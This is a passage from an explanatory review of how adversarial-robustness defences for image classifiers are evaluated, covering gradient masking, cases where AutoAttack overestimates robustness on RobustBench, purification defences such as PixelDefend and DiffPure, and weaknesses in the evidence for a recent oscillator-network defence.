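They applied the repairs to seven defences already suspected or known to be weak, using 100 test images for each. Accuracy fell from 67% to 9% for k-Winners-Take-All, from 48% to 0% for ensemble diversity, and from 32% to 0% for random image transformations. Two versions of APGD that differed only in their loss reduced one detector's accuracy to 3% and 68%, so a researcher who tried only the weaker version would have thought the detector fairly strong.

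The sixth indicator seems to give false alarms. Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six more recent defences, five of them from RobustBench. With no perturbation bound, the attack failed on two to five of ten images for each RobustBench model, and they called all these evaluations unreliable. Yet RobustBench lists no attack that has lowered the robust accuracy AutoAttack measured for any of these defences by more than 0.06 points. An attack can evidently get stuck far from the original image and still work well within 8/255. The sixth defence is more suspicious, because the unbounded attack failed on all ten images and the bounded attack left its accuracy at 90%.

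Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, concludes that loss curves from an attack do not reliably show how robust a model is. Durgule recorded every PGD step on small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Two networks, adversarially trained with bounds of 0.1 and 0.2, had similar average loss curves, which ended at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a bound of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%.

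However, the comparison mixes two bounds. The loss curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the networks had similar robust accuracies (73.0% and 75.3%), so similar curves are to be expected. The result on gradient direction is more useful. At a bound of 0.1, the gradients of the network trained at that bound pointed in much the same direction from one step to the next, with an average similarity of 0.76 in the early steps, on a scale from −1 to 1. The other network averaged 0.20, although it was slightly more robust at that bound. Erratic gradients are therefore a reason to test a model further, but they do not prove that it is masking its gradients.

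### Where AutoAttack overestimates

AutoAttack's fixed settings prevent many of these mistakes, but they do not adapt to a new defence. RobustBench lists a lower score than AutoAttack's for 16 of its 99 CIFAR-10 entries. For 11 of these, the lower score comes from adding the MultiTargeted attack, and the difference is at most 0.13 points. The other five entries all have unusual designs.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | Underlying robust network | Attack behind the lower score |
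|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% | APGD with BPDA |
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% | AutoAttack plus APGD examples from the underlying network |
| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | about 70.7% | An adaptive version of AutoAttack |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | none | APGD plus 30 restarts of Square Attack |

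The first three defences add a component to a network that is already robust. The addition appears to gain between 1.0 and 4.7 points under AutoAttack, but it loses between 0.6 and 2.4 points under the best known attack. The neural ODE defence replaces part of the network with a differential equation solved for every image. Adversarial examples computed on the original network transferred well enough to break this defence, so attackers did not need gradients through the equation.

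RobustBench flags AutoAttack's scores for the neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All as potentially unreliable, but not those for MeanSparse. The flag relies on Square Attack beating the gradient-based attacks, so it can't detect a problem that makes all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail.

Results for k-Winners-Take-All vary more than those for any other defence on the list. The defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the loss jumps and the gradient describes it only very close to that image. Pintor and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 35% and 28% with two versions of APGD, and 9% after averaging the gradient over 2,000 nearby points. In the strongest attack, Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 points and left 0.16% on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. With 100 steps, this attack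 takes two million gradient computations per image, tens of thousands of times the 20 to 40 in the original evaluation. The accuracies are not directly comparable because the networks and samples differ.

Most adversarially trained networks don't have this problem. For 83 of the 99 entries, RobustBench lists no score below AutoAttack's, although researchers have probably not tried an adaptive attack on all of them.

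### Purification from PixelDefend to DiffPure

Purification defences try to remove the perturbation before an ordinary network classifies the image. PixelDefend, one of the nine defences from 2018, used a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one nearby. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 0.031. They dismissed attacks on the whole system, arguing that gradients would vanish in the generative model and the computation would take too long. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradients with BPDA and lowered the accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

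Simpler filters fail in the same way. Pintor and colleagues tested an otherwise undefended network with a modified output layer, using JPEG compression to remove fine detail from its inputs. The network kept 74% accuracy on adversarial examples computed without the compression, but only about 1% when the attack took account of both the compression and the output layer.

DiffPure, the diffusion-based defence from 2022, combines PixelDefend's long computation with randomness, so an attacker must deal with vanishing gradients and average over many runs. A single pass takes 10.56 seconds per image, so an attack with 100 steps and 20 runs per step would take at least six hours per image on one processor, or about four months for the 512 images in DiffPure's evaluation. Researchers are therefore tempted to use fewer steps or approximate gradients. Athalye and colleagues reject any such limit on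 the attacker's computation, because making an attack take ten times as long does not make the defence more robust.

Later attacks substantially lowered DiffPure's accuracy, but papers still cite the older scores. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) lists DiffPure at 71.29% and a related 2023 method at 70.47%, and reports an improvement of 5.34 points over DiffPure. Carlini and colleagues advise against such comparisons. They argue that if a later attack lowers a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, new papers should compare with 80%, because the original result is wrong.

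### A warning sign in a new defence

The evidence for Habibi and colleagues' own recent defence is doubtful. The defence uses a network of coupled oscillators, whose internal states rotate and pull on one another. The network is trained without adversarial examples, first to predict one altered view of an image from another, without labels, and then to classify. Because the oscillators start in random states, the evaluation uses AutoAttack's version for random models, with gradients averaged over 20 runs. The reported robust accuracy is 76.63%, higher than that of any model on RobustBench, which does not accept random defences.

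Habibi and colleagues ran several of the recommended checks:

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack for random models | 76.63% |
| PGD examples transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Some of these results are reassuring. Square Attack does worse than the white-box attacks, and increasing PGD from 50 to 100 steps changes the result by only 0.4 points. But the transfer attack does six points better than AutoAttack, even though it uses no information about the defended network. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the score further.

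The score should be lower even without a new attack, because an image should count as robust only if it survives both AutoAttack and the transferred examples. About 70.6% of images survive both if the two attacks break largely the same images, and about 60.4% do if they break entirely different ones.

The transfer results also suggest that the first stage of training may raise the oscillator network's accuracy under AutoAttack partly by making gradients harder to follow. Without that stage, accuracy is lower under AutoAttack (64.98%) than under the transfer attack (67.05%), as expected. Adding the stage raises accuracy by 11.65 points under AutoAttack but by only 3.54 points under the transfer attack.

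Another reason for caution is that when each oscillator has four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rises to 92.06% and robust accuracy falls to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that robustness exists only in a narrow range of settings. It is also possible that the two-dimensional network masks its gradients and the four-dimensional one does not. Because the networks are otherwise so similar, computing adversarial examples on the four-dimensional one and transferring them to the two-dimensional one would help to decide between these explanations. The attack that exposed the neural ODE defence worked in much the same way.
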